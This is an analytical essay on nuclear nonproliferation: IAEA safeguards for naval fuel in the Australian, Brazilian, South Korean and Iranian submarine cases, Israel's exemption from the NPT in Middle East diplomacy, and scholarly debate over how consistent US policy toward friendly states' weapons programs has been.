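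The partners have the stronger legal case, because paragraph 14 exists for this purpose and does not mention a vote by the member states. But the phrase "appropriate action" is vague. James Casterton, a former chair of the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards, writes in Kwong and Dalton's collection that it is unclear whether the board will be asked for its approval.

Diverting the fuel would also be difficult. Australia would have to cut open a welded reactor, which would put the submarine out of service, and then extract the uranium in a chemical plant it does not have. Its American and British partners would probably notice the missing submarine. An Australian bomb program using this fuel is therefore very unlikely.

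The IAEA still has a verification problem because paragraph 14 requires Australia to report the fuel's quantity and composition, which are classified. Casterton suggests that inspectors might have to accept nominal figures and find some way to confirm that the fuel is still there, such as visiting submarines in port or dry dock. The navies are unlikely to allow the agency's usual seals and remote monitoring equipment on a submarine in service.

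### Acton's argument and Brazil's submarine

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, criticized AUKUS soon after its announcement because he worried about the precedent, although he did not expect Australia to seek a bomb. No state had used paragraph 14 to remove material from inspection, and one that tried would have faced suspicion. After Australia does so with American support, a government that wants nuclear weapons could use a submarine program as cover and expect a milder reaction. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, also said in October 2021 that it "cannot be excluded" that others would use the precedent to pursue nuclear submarines (Koh 2022).

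Defenders can reply that paragraph 14 was available to every NPT member long before AUKUS, and that Australia could set a demanding example. A country with a secret weapons program would find it hard to match Australia's Additional Protocol, imported fuel and pledge not to enrich uranium. This argument works only if Washington holds later applicants to the same conditions.

Brazil has been working toward a nuclear submarine for more than four decades. Its navy runs the country's enrichment program and will make low-enriched fuel for a Brazilian reactor, while France helps with the non-nuclear parts of the submarine. The fuel would be much less useful for a bomb than Australia's, but Brazil can enrich uranium itself, and the fuel will be easier to remove because the submarines will need refueling several times.

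Article 13 of Brazil's safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, covers naval fuel. Safeguards continue under "special procedures" instead of stopping, but Brazil and the IAEA still have to agree on those procedures. Brazil has no Additional Protocol, but Casterton suggests that it could voluntarily accept some of the protocol's measures, including wider access to its naval sites.

China and Russia have concentrated on Australia and said much less about Brazil. They point to the highly enriched fuel and its transfer by nuclear-weapon states, which do distinguish Australia's case from Brazil's. Casterton thinks their concerns are largely geopolitical, and neither has the same reason to fear a Brazilian submarine in the South Atlantic as China has to fear an Australian one in the Pacific.

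### South Korea's approval without fuel

South Korea had considered nuclear submarines for about two decades before President Trump agreed to the idea at a summit with President Lee Jae Myung in October 2025. Trump said South Korea would build its submarine in Philadelphia. By June 2026 the two governments were working on the understanding that it would be built in South Korea, according to *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026).

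The joint fact sheet of November 2025 recorded American approval for the submarines and a promise to work together on finding fuel. It also said that Washington supported "the process that will lead to" civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. At the summit, Seoul also promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs.

On 6 November 2026 South Korea's arms procurement agency approved the basic plan for the submarine project, Jang Bogo N. Work is to start in 2027, with a launch in the mid-2030s and entry into service later that decade. The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reports that Washington has agreed to submarines running on uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. But no agreement yet commits anyone to supply the fuel.

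The legal route is also unsettled. Seoul wants a separate agreement under Section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers military nuclear cooperation, and a procurement official cited AUKUS as the precedent (Bahk 2026, *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*). Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, expects the process to take more than a year and to need support in Congress (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

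Some South Korean analysts expect closer scrutiny from Democrats, who take control of Congress in January. South Korean lawmakers from both main parties plan to visit Washington to lobby Democratic leaders.

| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned fuel | Weapons-grade uranium | Low-enriched uranium | Uranium below 20 percent |
| Fuel supplier | United States and Britain | Brazilian navy | Unsettled; Seoul wants American fuel |
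| IAEA provision | Article 14 | Article 13 | Article 14 |
| Additional Protocol | Yes | No | Yes |
| Own enrichment | Renounced for this program | Yes | Seeking American support |
| First submarine in service | Early 2030s | Late 2030s | Late 2030s |

Grossi told the IAEA board in September that South Korea had formally asked the agency to start consultations on an Article 14 arrangement (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). On 18 November China's ambassador objected, saying that the board and all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel. The State Department replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate (Alaska Native News, *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, 2026).

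### The request to enrich and reprocess

South Korea's request to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel is legally separate from the submarines. The country wants enrichment so that its power reactors depend less on foreign fuel, and reprocessing to deal with its growing stock of used fuel. Its officials can point out that Japan, another American ally, does both. American critics, including some in Congress, fear that an enrichment plant would bring South Korea closer to a bomb. Kang warned that public calls in South Korea for nuclear weapons make the negotiations harder.

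The fact sheet supports South Korean enrichment only for peaceful uses, so *South Korea's SSN debate* (Kim and Yoo 2026) goes too far when it argues that the fact sheet would let Seoul maintain its own fuel supply for submarines. Paragraph 14 would also stop South Korea from fueling submarines with any uranium it had promised to use only peacefully. To make its own submarine fuel, South Korea would need uranium and equipment free of such promises, or new consent from its suppliers.

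Still, the two requests are riskier together than separately. If South Korea had an enrichment plant and an arrangement that took some uranium out of normal inspection, it could later decide to build a bomb and enrich that uranium further at a secret site. Producing fuel enriched to just under 20 percent takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. There is no evidence that Seoul plans this, and its Additional Protocol would help inspectors look for a secret plant. But Washington forced South Korea to give up a reprocessing plant in 1976 because it feared a similar outcome, and it has not asked Seoul for a pledge like Australia's.

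### Would Washington accept an Iranian naval reactor?

Iran's safeguards agreement contains the same Article 14 and has been in force since 1974, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. In June 2012 an Iranian navy commander said that Iran had begun early design work on a nuclear submarine. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization said in 2013 that naval reactors might need uranium enriched to between 45 and 56 percent. In December 2016 President Hassan Rouhani ordered work on naval nuclear propulsion after Congress extended American sanctions, and in 2018 Iran told the IAEA that it had decided to pursue it. Iran is not known to have built a naval reactor.

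The United States has gone to war over Iran's enrichment, so it would almost certainly reject an Iranian submarine program that removed highly enriched uranium from inspection. It would object largely because the IAEA's board has twice found Iran non-compliant, Iran no longer applies the Additional Protocol, and Iran would make the fuel in its own plants.

A closer comparison with AUKUS would be Russia offering Iran a sealed submarine reactor that Iran could not refuel. The AUKUS partners' legal argument would apply equally to that transfer, provided Iran met its safeguards obligations. American officials would probably still oppose it, because they would not trust Iran to leave the reactor sealed or want an adversary to have the submarine. Their support for Australia therefore depends on trust and military interest as well as the law.

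Henry Sokolski of NPEC, a Washington nonproliferation group, calls the American approach to nuclear fuel-making a "hodgepodge" because the United States opposes fuel-making in Iran but endorses it in South Korea. He wants exporters to distinguish more clearly between safe and dangerous nuclear activities, and governments to agree in advance on penalties for any state that breaks its NPT promises.

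A common rule for submarines could require a country to import sealed reactors, have an Additional Protocol and not enrich uranium at home. Australia would qualify, but Iran and Brazil would not, and Brazil would meet none of the three conditions. South Korea would also fail if Washington gave it the consent it wants to enrich uranium. According to InDepthNews, the AUKUS partners at first claimed the authority to set the standard for suspending safeguards on naval fuel, but backed down after sustained international criticism.

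## Israel's exemption as a grievance in Middle East diplomacy

In 1995 Arab governments agreed to make the NPT permanent alongside a resolution calling on every Middle Eastern state to join it. Israel has stayed outside the treaty, and the United States has tolerated its weapons since the understanding of 1969. Arab states have complained about this exemption at nuclear conferences ever since, and Egypt has refused some new obligations while the exemption lasts.

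### The bargain of 1995

The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for fixed periods. The United States wanted an indefinite extension, but Egypt and other Arab states did not want to bind themselves permanently while Israel kept its weapons.

Extending the treaty required only a simple majority, so the Arab states could not block it. But the United States wanted to avoid a divisive vote, so it joined Britain and Russia in sponsoring a resolution that called for a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The conference adopted both the extension and the resolution without a vote.

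The resolution called on all states in the region to join the NPT and accept comprehensive safeguards. It also asked the nuclear-weapon states to make their "utmost efforts" toward the zone. But it did not name Israel or set a deadline. It also endorsed the Middle East peace process, which Israel could cite when arguing that peace should come first.

In a 2024 debate, Egypt said the 1995 resolution on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction was adopted in exchange for the indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Meeting* (2024). After 1995, the Arab states could no longer threaten to withhold the extension, though work on the zone had barely begun.

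### The conference planned for 2012

The NPT review conference of 2000 named Israel and reaffirmed the importance of its joining the treaty. In 2010 the members agreed that the UN secretary-general and the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution on the Middle East would convene a conference in 2012 on a regional zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The Obama administration accepted the plan but criticized the text for singling out Israel.

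Finland agreed to host the conference, but it never took place. Israel wanted to discuss regional security in general, including conventional weapons, while the Arab states wanted to focus on weapons of mass destruction. In November 2012 the United States announced that the organizers could not convene the conference. Egypt walked out of an NPT preparatory meeting in protest the following April. Israeli and Arab diplomats later met in Switzerland but could not agree on an agenda.

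At the 2015 review conference, the final draft would have required the secretary-general to convene the meeting on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction by March 2016, whether or not Israel had agreed to the agenda. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected this, and the conference ended without an agreed document. Many governments were also unhappy with the draft's weak language on disarmament, but the dispute over the zone was what prevented agreement.

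### UN talks without Israel or the United States

The Arab states then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could approve a conference over American and Israeli objections. In 2018 the Assembly asked the secretary-general to hold a one-week session every year until the region had negotiated a treaty. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces the mandate, which requires the region's states to make all decisions by consensus. If it attended, Israel could therefore block any text.

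Israel and the United States have stayed away from the conference. Iran and all 22 members of the Arab League attended the first session in November 2019, and Britain, China, France and Russia sent observers. According to Egypt, the organizers left the Israeli and American seats empty to show that the invitation still stood.

Some of the terms the participants have discussed for a zone treaty would make it harder for Israel to join. In 2023 they agreed that a state would have to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state before joining the zone. Israel would have to give up its weapons first and negotiate about its neighbors' obligations from outside the zone treaty. Africa's zone treaty, by comparison, gives the IAEA a role in verifying the destruction of nuclear weapons, according to the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025).

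Some participants want the treaty to require the Additional Protocol, while others insist that it remain voluntary. One proposal would bring the treaty into force only after every state in the region had ratified it, so Israel could block it by not ratifying. The seventh session was due in November 2026.

### Two kinds of vote at the IAEA

Arab states have also taken the issue to the IAEA's annual General Conference. They have proposed a nonbinding resolution called "Israeli nuclear capabilities", which urges Israel to join the NPT and accept full inspection. It passed in 2009 but failed in each of the next four votes.

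| Year | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 49 | 45 | Adopted |
| 2010 | 46 | 51 | Rejected |
| 2013 | 43 | 51 | Rejected |
| 2014 | 45 | 58 | Rejected |
| 2015 | 43 | 61 | Rejected |

The Forward's *U.N. Nuclear Group Rejects Criticism of Israel* reported that the Arab states revived the resolution in 2013 to show their frustration over the lack of progress on the zone. They stopped submitting a draft resolution after 2015 but have kept the item on the agenda. In the IAEA's *Communication received from the Resident Representative of Israel* (2025), Israel argues that the item politicizes the conference and falls outside the agency's mandate.

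Egypt proposes a separate resolution every year that calls for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, and it receives much more support. In 2024 the conference adopted it by 112 votes to none, with the United States and Israel among the nine abstentions. Israel had asked for a separate vote on a paragraph about joining the NPT. That vote was 112 to one, with seven abstentions, and Israel cast the only vote against. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia voted with Egypt both times.

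These results suggest that many governments want Israel under safeguards but do not want to censure it by name. Egypt's resolution received 120 votes in 2025, according to Ahram Online's *IAEA General Conference adopts Egypt’s resolution on nuclear safeguards in Middle East* (2025). The conference adopted it again in September 2026.

The United States has shown it would respond more strongly to a vote with practical consequences. In 1982 the conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and Washington suspended its participation in the agency for several months. In September 2025 Iran proposed a resolution against attacks on nuclear sites. According to diplomats cited in Naharnet's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure*, American officials raised the possibility of cutting the agency's funding if members both adopted the resolution and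 moved to restrict Israel's rights. Iran then withdrew the resolution.

The IAEA's board treats Iran very differently from Israel. Diplomats said on 9 September 2026 that the board had reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations, the first such report in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The board could not make the same finding about Israel's weapons program, because Israel has never accepted comprehensive safeguards. Iran and the Arab states see this as the central unfairness, since a government that joins the NPT can face penalties for work that Israel can do without inspection.

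### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's members met in New York in April and May 2026, during the ceasefire that followed the second round of American and Israeli attacks on Iran. On the first day, the United States objected to Iran's nomination as one of the meeting's 35 vice presidents, a largely ceremonial role.

Early drafts of the outcome document discussed Iran's safeguards violations and the attacks on its nuclear facilities. The United Nations reports that the final version replaced these passages with a single paragraph in brackets, meaning that members had not agreed on it. The paragraph, which *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) quotes in full, expressed "serious concern" about unresolved safeguards violations, called for a return to compliance and stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons."

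*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the American delegation insisted on naming Iran in the draft. Iran rejected the reference and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to submit the document for approval, so neither government had to block it formally. The United States blamed Iran for the failure. It then proposed adopting the section on improving the review process as a separate decision, but Russia and China opposed this.

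Israel's status outside the NPT mattered much less than it had in 2015. The final draft had its own section on the Middle East and, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), would have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. The American representative said his delegation had been ready to accept that draft, so the language on the zone was not what kept the United States from agreeing.

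Israel's exemption still affected the argument over the war. Iran and some other states complained that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked the inspected facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Others said the fighting made negotiations on the zone more urgent. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the conference's failure, but notes that disputes over North Korea and a Russian-occupied power plant in Ukraine could also have prevented agreement.

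### The American and Israeli replies

Israel's defenders have a strong legal point, since a state outside the NPT does not violate the treaty by having nuclear weapons. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran did join, and Israel cites their violations as evidence that NPT membership does not guarantee security in the Middle East. In 1981 the Security Council, with American support, called on Israel to place its facilities under safeguards but imposed no penalty for refusing.

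This reply does not fully answer the Arab complaint against Washington. The United States sponsored the 1995 resolution and accepted its call for "utmost efforts". It could not promise that Israel would join, because the zone depends on an agreement among the states of the region. But it could attend the UN conference as an observer, as the other four nuclear-weapon states have done, without committing itself or Israel to anything.

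Israel also argues that a zone must follow a comprehensive peace and full compliance with existing agreements. Several Arab states do not recognize Israel, and Iran has called for its destruction, so Israeli leaders have good reason to doubt that a new treaty would protect them as well as their own weapons do. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, replies that safeguards would help create peace and need not wait for it.

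The peace-first position has some basis in the 1995 resolution, but it postpones any Israeli obligation indefinitely, because a single hostile government can keep its condition from being met. Israel made peace with Egypt in 1979 and Jordan in 1994, and established relations with the UAE and Bahrain in 2020, without changing its nuclear policy. Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty opened for signature in 1967, although Argentina and Brazil did not fully join until 1994. But neither country had nuclear weapons to give up, so Israel would be making a much larger concession.

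The United States says it supports a zone as a long-term goal but wants the region to return to consensus. In the 2024 debate, its representative noted that IAEA members had adopted the safeguards resolution by consensus until its sponsors abandoned that approach in 2006. She also urged every state in the region to bring an Additional Protocol into force, though Washington's 2026 nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia does not require one.

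### Where the exemption changed policy

Egypt is the best evidence that Israel's exemption affects what other states accept. It has no Additional Protocol, and it told the IAEA in 2024 that the agency should first bring every country under comprehensive safeguards. It has also refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, citing Israel's position outside the NPT. Egypt has refused both for decades, although doing so has somewhat damaged its reputation as a supporter of disarmament.

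But Israel's exemption cannot by itself explain Egypt's refusal, because other Arab governments have the same complaint and have made different choices. According to the IAEA's background document, ten of the Arab League's 22 members had an Additional Protocol in force by September 2025. They included Jordan, Morocco, Kuwait and the UAE, and the UAE also gave up enrichment.

Egypt may have other reasons to avoid closer inspection, given the undeclared nuclear work reported to the IAEA's board in 2005. Refusing the Additional Protocol has also done Egypt little harm, since Russia is building four power reactors there without requiring it. Egypt may also be withholding its signature as leverage. Nobody can test whether it would sign if Israel accepted safeguards, but its long and consistent policy makes it plausible that the grievance is a real cause of its refusal.

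The grievance over Israel's exemption has had little effect on NPT membership. Every Arab state has joined the treaty and none has left. Its effect on diplomacy is easier to trace, since the 2015 NPT review conference failed directly because of the dispute over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The main obstacles at the two failed conferences since then were Russia's war in Ukraine and the conflict with Iran.

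Iran seems to have used the exemption mainly as an argument. Its representatives regularly accuse the United States of double standards, and many governments find the charge persuasive. But Iran began its secret centrifuge work around 1985, during its war with Iraq, and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal. Israel's legal status had not changed at either point, so it cannot explain when Iran made those decisions.

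## Consistent strategy or geopolitics?

Arab and Iranian diplomats point to American tolerance of Israel's nuclear weapons as proof of a double standard. Some scholars who have studied the declassified records argue that Washington has opposed nearly every new nuclear program since the 1960s, including those of its friends. Others reply that it gave way whenever it needed the country's help with something more urgent.

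### Five explanations

Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, makes the broadest claim for consistency. Historians usually explain American foreign policy after 1945 by two aims, containing the Soviet Union and opening the world economy. Gavin adds a third, "inhibition", which means slowing, halting and reversing the spread of nuclear weapons, and limiting the damage when that fails. He argues that the United States pursued this aim against both friends and adversaries, to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action. If he is right, we would expect the United States to have opposed a friend's program even when doing so strained relations.

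*Keeping the bombs in the basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) argues that Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, which seem to contradict Gavin, are less exceptional than they look. Washington first tried to stop all three programs. When it failed, it made deals to keep the three governments from testing a weapon, declaring it or passing nuclear material to others. Rabinowitz and Miller count these deals as part of nonproliferation policy. Their account predicts that the United States will apply real pressure early on and fall back on such deals once the bomb is within reach.

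Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, the subject of Saunders and colleagues' roundtable, describes a policy that changed over time. Before 1964, Washington decided case by case and seriously considered letting some allies have nuclear weapons. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made officials fear a "domino effect", in which one new nuclear state leads to several more. American intelligence had predicted in 1963 that India probably would not respond to a Chinese test with its own weapons program, but after the test it put the chances at "better than even".

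President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, whether some proliferation might be acceptable. According to the Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025), the committee concluded unanimously that new arsenals would gravely threaten American security, even if they belonged to friendly countries. Miller sees India's 1974 test as the start of a second tightening of U.S. nonproliferation policy, which produced the sanctions laws and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

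Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, explains why the fear of dominoes matters so much. An adversary's bomb is always bad for the United States, but an ally's could help deter a common enemy and free American forces for other tasks, and stopping it could damage the alliance. Officials should therefore decide case by case if they think they can limit the spread to a few friends, but oppose every new arsenal if they expect each one to lead to others, some of them hostile. Miller also expects a secret, untested arsenal to prompt fewer countries to build their own, which would help explain why Washington tolerated Israel's.

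Matthew Kroenig, the Georgetown strategist, argues that a country that can send its forces almost anywhere has the most to lose from a new nuclear state, because it can no longer safely use force there. His argument implies that American opposition depends on how much a new arsenal would limit American power, even if the owner is friendly. Miller objects that military reach changes slowly, so it cannot explain why policy shifted so sharply after 1964.

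Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute enforcement to collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each superpower at first saw advantages in letting some of its clients have the bomb, but the other could do the same. President Kennedy, for example, worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with nuclear weapons. If both superpowers armed their clients, each would gain little and lose influence over them, so they did better by enforcing a general ban together. Most states accepted the ban willingly, which left only a few to coerce. On this theory, enforcement should be strict while the great powers cooperate and weaker when they stop.

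Coe and Miller disagree about when the change began. Coe points to measures that Kennedy took from 1961, after France's first test, including tighter American control over nuclear weapons in Europe. Miller answers that Kennedy later offered France missiles to carry its nuclear weapons if it joined a shared NATO force, and that the United States dropped the plan for that force only after China's test.

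### The critics and Miller's reply

In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), four scholars reviewed the articles by Gavin, by Rabinowitz and Miller, and by Coe and Vaynman. The Italian historian Leopoldo Nuti was the most critical. He argues that Cold War strategy "clearly trumped" nonproliferation for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. He also thinks that US policy tightened in the 1960s because Soviet missiles could now reach the United States, which made avoiding nuclear war more important to Washington than strengthening its allies with nuclear weapons. He considers this a deeper cause than China's nuclear test or trouble with France.

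Nuti adds that the Soviet Union behaved similarly. In 1967 and 1968 it was annoyed by India's criticism of the NPT, which might have encouraged West Germany not to sign. By 1974 West Germany had signed, and the Soviet Union did not criticize India's test. If both superpowers enforced the rule selectively, American politics alone cannot explain the exceptions.

The historian Hal Brands is more sympathetic. He credits the no-test deals with some success, since South Africa never openly revealed its weapons before giving them up. But he suspects that Rabinowitz and Miller overstate how steadily Washington opposed Pakistan's program, citing Harold Brown's remark to Deng Xiaoping about setting the issue aside.

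Julia Macdonald asks whether Washington would have pushed harder if these countries had mattered less to it, for example by requiring Israel to sign the NPT to get its Phantom jets. President Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage. But he had also forbidden pressuring other countries to join the NPT, so his refusal does not prove that Israel's strategic value was the reason.

Macdonald also argues that Gavin's theory is harder to disprove because Gavin counts so many policies as tools of inhibition, including alliances, reactor sales and even the stationing of nuclear weapons abroad. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA, warns that officials and scholars have exaggerated the consistency of American policy when this was politically useful. A paper from the Johnson years claimed that every administration since the Second World War had tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.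 It did not mention Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology, which many historians think made proliferation easier.

The 2017 forum included no replies, but Miller answered similar criticism in Saunders and colleagues' roundtable. The historian Jayita Sarkar had listed exceptions to American policy from the years in which Miller considers it strictest, including Johnson's 1966 decision to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions and Carter's fuel shipments to India. She concluded that the United States aspired to a universal policy but applied it selectively.

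Miller conceded that Washington had not enforced the rule equally everywhere. He still saw a large change, because after 1964 the United States used threats and sanctions much more often, including against allies. He also claimed that the United States did not help nuclear-armed allies develop their arsenals after 1964. This is wrong, since Nixon and Ford secretly helped France improve its missiles, and Britain kept buying American submarine missiles. But both countries had the bomb before 1964, so the mistake does not undermine his argument about new nuclear states.

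Matthew Fuhrmann objected that the fear of one country's bomb leading others to build their own was not new in 1964. A CIA memorandum of May 1957 had already called it "almost certain" that West Germany would follow if France built a bomb. He also found it odd that Nixon lost interest in nonproliferation within five years if China's test had transformed American policy. Miller replied that the fears grew stronger after 1964, though he accepted that the size of the change is uncertain. Fuhrmann suggested that some leaders may need to experience a test themselves, and Miller agreed that this seems to fit Nixon. Kissinger's behavior in 1974 gives this some support, because he avoided punishing India for its nuclear test but began organizing the nuclear exporters within months.

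### Eleven confrontations compared

The table compares eleven confrontations with eight friendly or nonaligned states. "Strategic need" means what Washington wanted from the country at the time and could lose by pressing too hard. The codes are rough judgments, and some are debatable.

| Confrontation | Dependence on Washington | Rival strategic need | Program when confronted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
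| West Germany, 1954–69 | High | High | Exploring options | Backed down |
| France, 1960s | Low | Medium | Bomb tested | Kept its arsenal |
| Israel, 1963 | Low | Low | Reactor and separation plant under construction | Admitted visitors, continued |
| Israel, 1969 | Medium | Medium | Devices assembled | Kept them undeclared |
| South Korea, 1974–76 | High | Medium | Reprocessing plant ordered | Gave up the plant |
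| India, 1974–82 | Low | Medium | Device tested | Kept its weapons option |
| Taiwan, 1976–77 | High | Low | Reactor running, laboratory reprocessing | Stopped, later resumed |
| South Africa, 1977–89 | Low | Medium, then high | Apparent test site | Did not test, built six bombs |
| Pakistan, 1979 | Medium | Low until December | Enrichment plant under construction | Continued |
| Taiwan, 1988 | High | Low | Hot cells under construction | Stopped |
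| Pakistan, 1990 | Medium | Low | Bomb cores made | Kept them |

The outcomes tracked most closely with how dependent each state was on the United States. Highly dependent states backed down in all four of their confrontations, although Taiwan restarted its program after backing down the first time. In the other seven confrontations, American pressure at most slowed the program or kept it hidden.

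The stage of the program also mattered. None of these states gave up finished bombs or bomb cores under American pressure, though South Africa later dismantled its weapons for its own reasons. But confronting a program early was not enough. Israel in 1963 and Pakistan in 1979 still lacked the material for a bomb when the United States confronted them, and neither depended on Washington enough to stop.

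Washington's strategic need for a country explains well how hard it pushed against that country's nuclear program, so Nuti's argument accounts for much of the American effort. Pakistan is the clearest example, because American aid stopped and resumed as Washington's need for help in Afghanistan changed, while the nuclear program continued. But strategic need is a poor guide to whether countries gave in. West Germany was essential to the defense of Europe and still backed down, while Pakistan continued its program in 1990 after Washington had less use for it. Miller's emphasis on dependence explains much of the pattern in these outcomes.

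Whether a country was an ally explains little by itself about how Washington responded. South Korea and France were both treaty allies. In 1975 the Ford administration threatened South Korea's reactor loans over a plant that was still only planned, yet that June Ford approved more help for French nuclear missiles. France already had the bomb and could manage without American help, while neither was true of South Korea. This contrast supports the idea that Washington first tries to prevent a new arsenal and later seeks influence over it. The French case is harder to reconcile with a strict reading of Gavin, because the United States was helping to improve an existing arsenal.

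Kroenig's theory fits some of the same evidence. A South Korean or Taiwanese bomb could have drawn American forces into a nuclear crisis, while a French one did little to restrict them. But a nuclear-armed Israel or Pakistan could also limit American action in its region, and Washington accepted both.

The record on superpower collusion is mixed. The Soviet Union warned Washington about South Africa's apparent test site in 1977, as Coe and Vaynman would expect. But it also replaced Canada as India's nuclear supplier after the 1974 test, which weakened the pressure on India. Nuti adds that Israel also enforced nonproliferation by bombing reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

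The 2008 exemption for India is the hardest case for any theory that the United States has steadily opposed proliferation. India had not become more dependent, and its program was far more advanced than in 1974. The main change was that Washington wanted a partner in Asia, and it stopped asking India to limit its weapons.

### Why treaty allies stopped more often

No American treaty ally has acquired nuclear weapons since France tested in 1960. West Germany and South Korea backed down, and so did Taiwan in 1977, when it still had a defense treaty with the United States. Israel, South Africa and Pakistan had no comparable guarantee, and all three built nuclear weapons.

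Treaty allies also tend to rely on American troops, weapons and fuel, so it is hard to tell whether the guarantee or the dependence stopped them. Brands raises this question about West Germany and South Korea, where the guarantee came with large American forces. France and Taiwan help to separate the two explanations. France had a treaty but depended little on Washington, and it kept its weapons. In 1988 Taiwan no longer had a treaty but still needed American arms and reactor fuel, and it gave up its weapons program. Both cases suggest that dependence matters more than the treaty, though in Taiwan the CIA's informant and a new president also helped.

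Timing also explains part of the pattern. The Belfer Center notes that Britain and France built their weapons before the United States had a firm nonproliferation policy, and that Israel probably did as well. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Sweden, which was neutral during the Cold War and gave up its weapons program in the 1960s. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) lists Sweden among the American successes.

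Eight states are too few to settle the matter. The three that depended heavily on Washington (West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan) were also the only three that backed down. If each state counts once and dependence had no effect, the chance of such a perfect match would be 1 in 56. But by 1969 France had stopped selling warplanes to Israel, which badly wanted American ones instead, so one could reasonably code Israel's dependence as high too. The three states that backed down would then be among four highly dependent ones, and the chance of a match that good would rise to 1 in 14.

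Even these odds are too generous, because anyone who codes the cases today knows how they ended and may be tempted to call a state dependent because it gave in. The cases also influenced one another, since Washington's bargain with Israel was a model for its later deals with South Africa and Pakistan. The Belfer Center considers history a poor guide to how Washington should respond if an ally builds a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan gave in before the United States had to carry out its most serious threats, so nobody knows whether it would have abandoned either ally.

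### Less leverage and more tolerance

A policy can weaken because a government has less power to enforce it or because it no longer wants to. Anderson and colleagues argue mainly that American power to enforce nonproliferation is declining because of China's rise, political polarization at home and a loss of legitimacy abroad.

The United States has most visibly lost leverage over friendly states in the reactor market. American companies supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors started since 2000, compared with 19 from Russia and China. A buyer that dislikes American conditions can therefore go elsewhere. Washington also has to offer more to keep its allies satisfied. Anderson and colleagues cite the Washington Declaration of April 2023, in which the United States promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear planning and more visible deployments, and Seoul repeated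 its promise not to build a bomb.

Polarization makes American promises less reliable. The Senate approved the START arms control treaty with 93 votes in 1992, but its successor, New START, received 71 in 2010. After President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal, 72 percent of Iranians in one survey agreed that concessions were not worthwhile because Iran could not trust other powers to honor an agreement. Allies similarly have to decide whether they can trust the United States to protect them.

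Events since 2023 support only part of this argument. The Saudi agreement of 2026, which lacks the gold standard and the Additional Protocol, is the kind of weaker bargain Anderson and colleagues expected. They also thought American military threats against Iran had lost credibility, but the United States has since bombed the country in two campaigns. The bombing shows that the United States is willing to enforce nonproliferation, but it is weaker evidence that enforcement can succeed, because it did not restore inspectors' access to Iran's enriched uranium.

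There is also some evidence that the United States has become less willing to oppose friendly states' nuclear programs. As a candidate in 2016, Trump suggested that Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons might be inevitable and even useful. Before joining the second Trump administration, Elbridge Colby argued that the balance of power with China should sometimes come before nonproliferation. As under secretary of defense for policy, however, he said the United States would "strenuously oppose" new arsenals, particularly in Europe.

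Chevreuil found similar uncertainty in her 42 interviews with experts in 2026. Thirty thought Washington was very unlikely to adopt allied proliferation as formal policy. Seven found it increasingly plausible that the United States would choose "silent acquiescence," neither helping an ally build a bomb nor trying hard to stop it. Thirty-three thought American limits on sensitive technology were becoming more selective, and 35 thought the government's usual process for reviewing such decisions had weakened or disappeared. Because these experts worked at think tanks and universities, their answers reflect the debate in Washington better than government policy.

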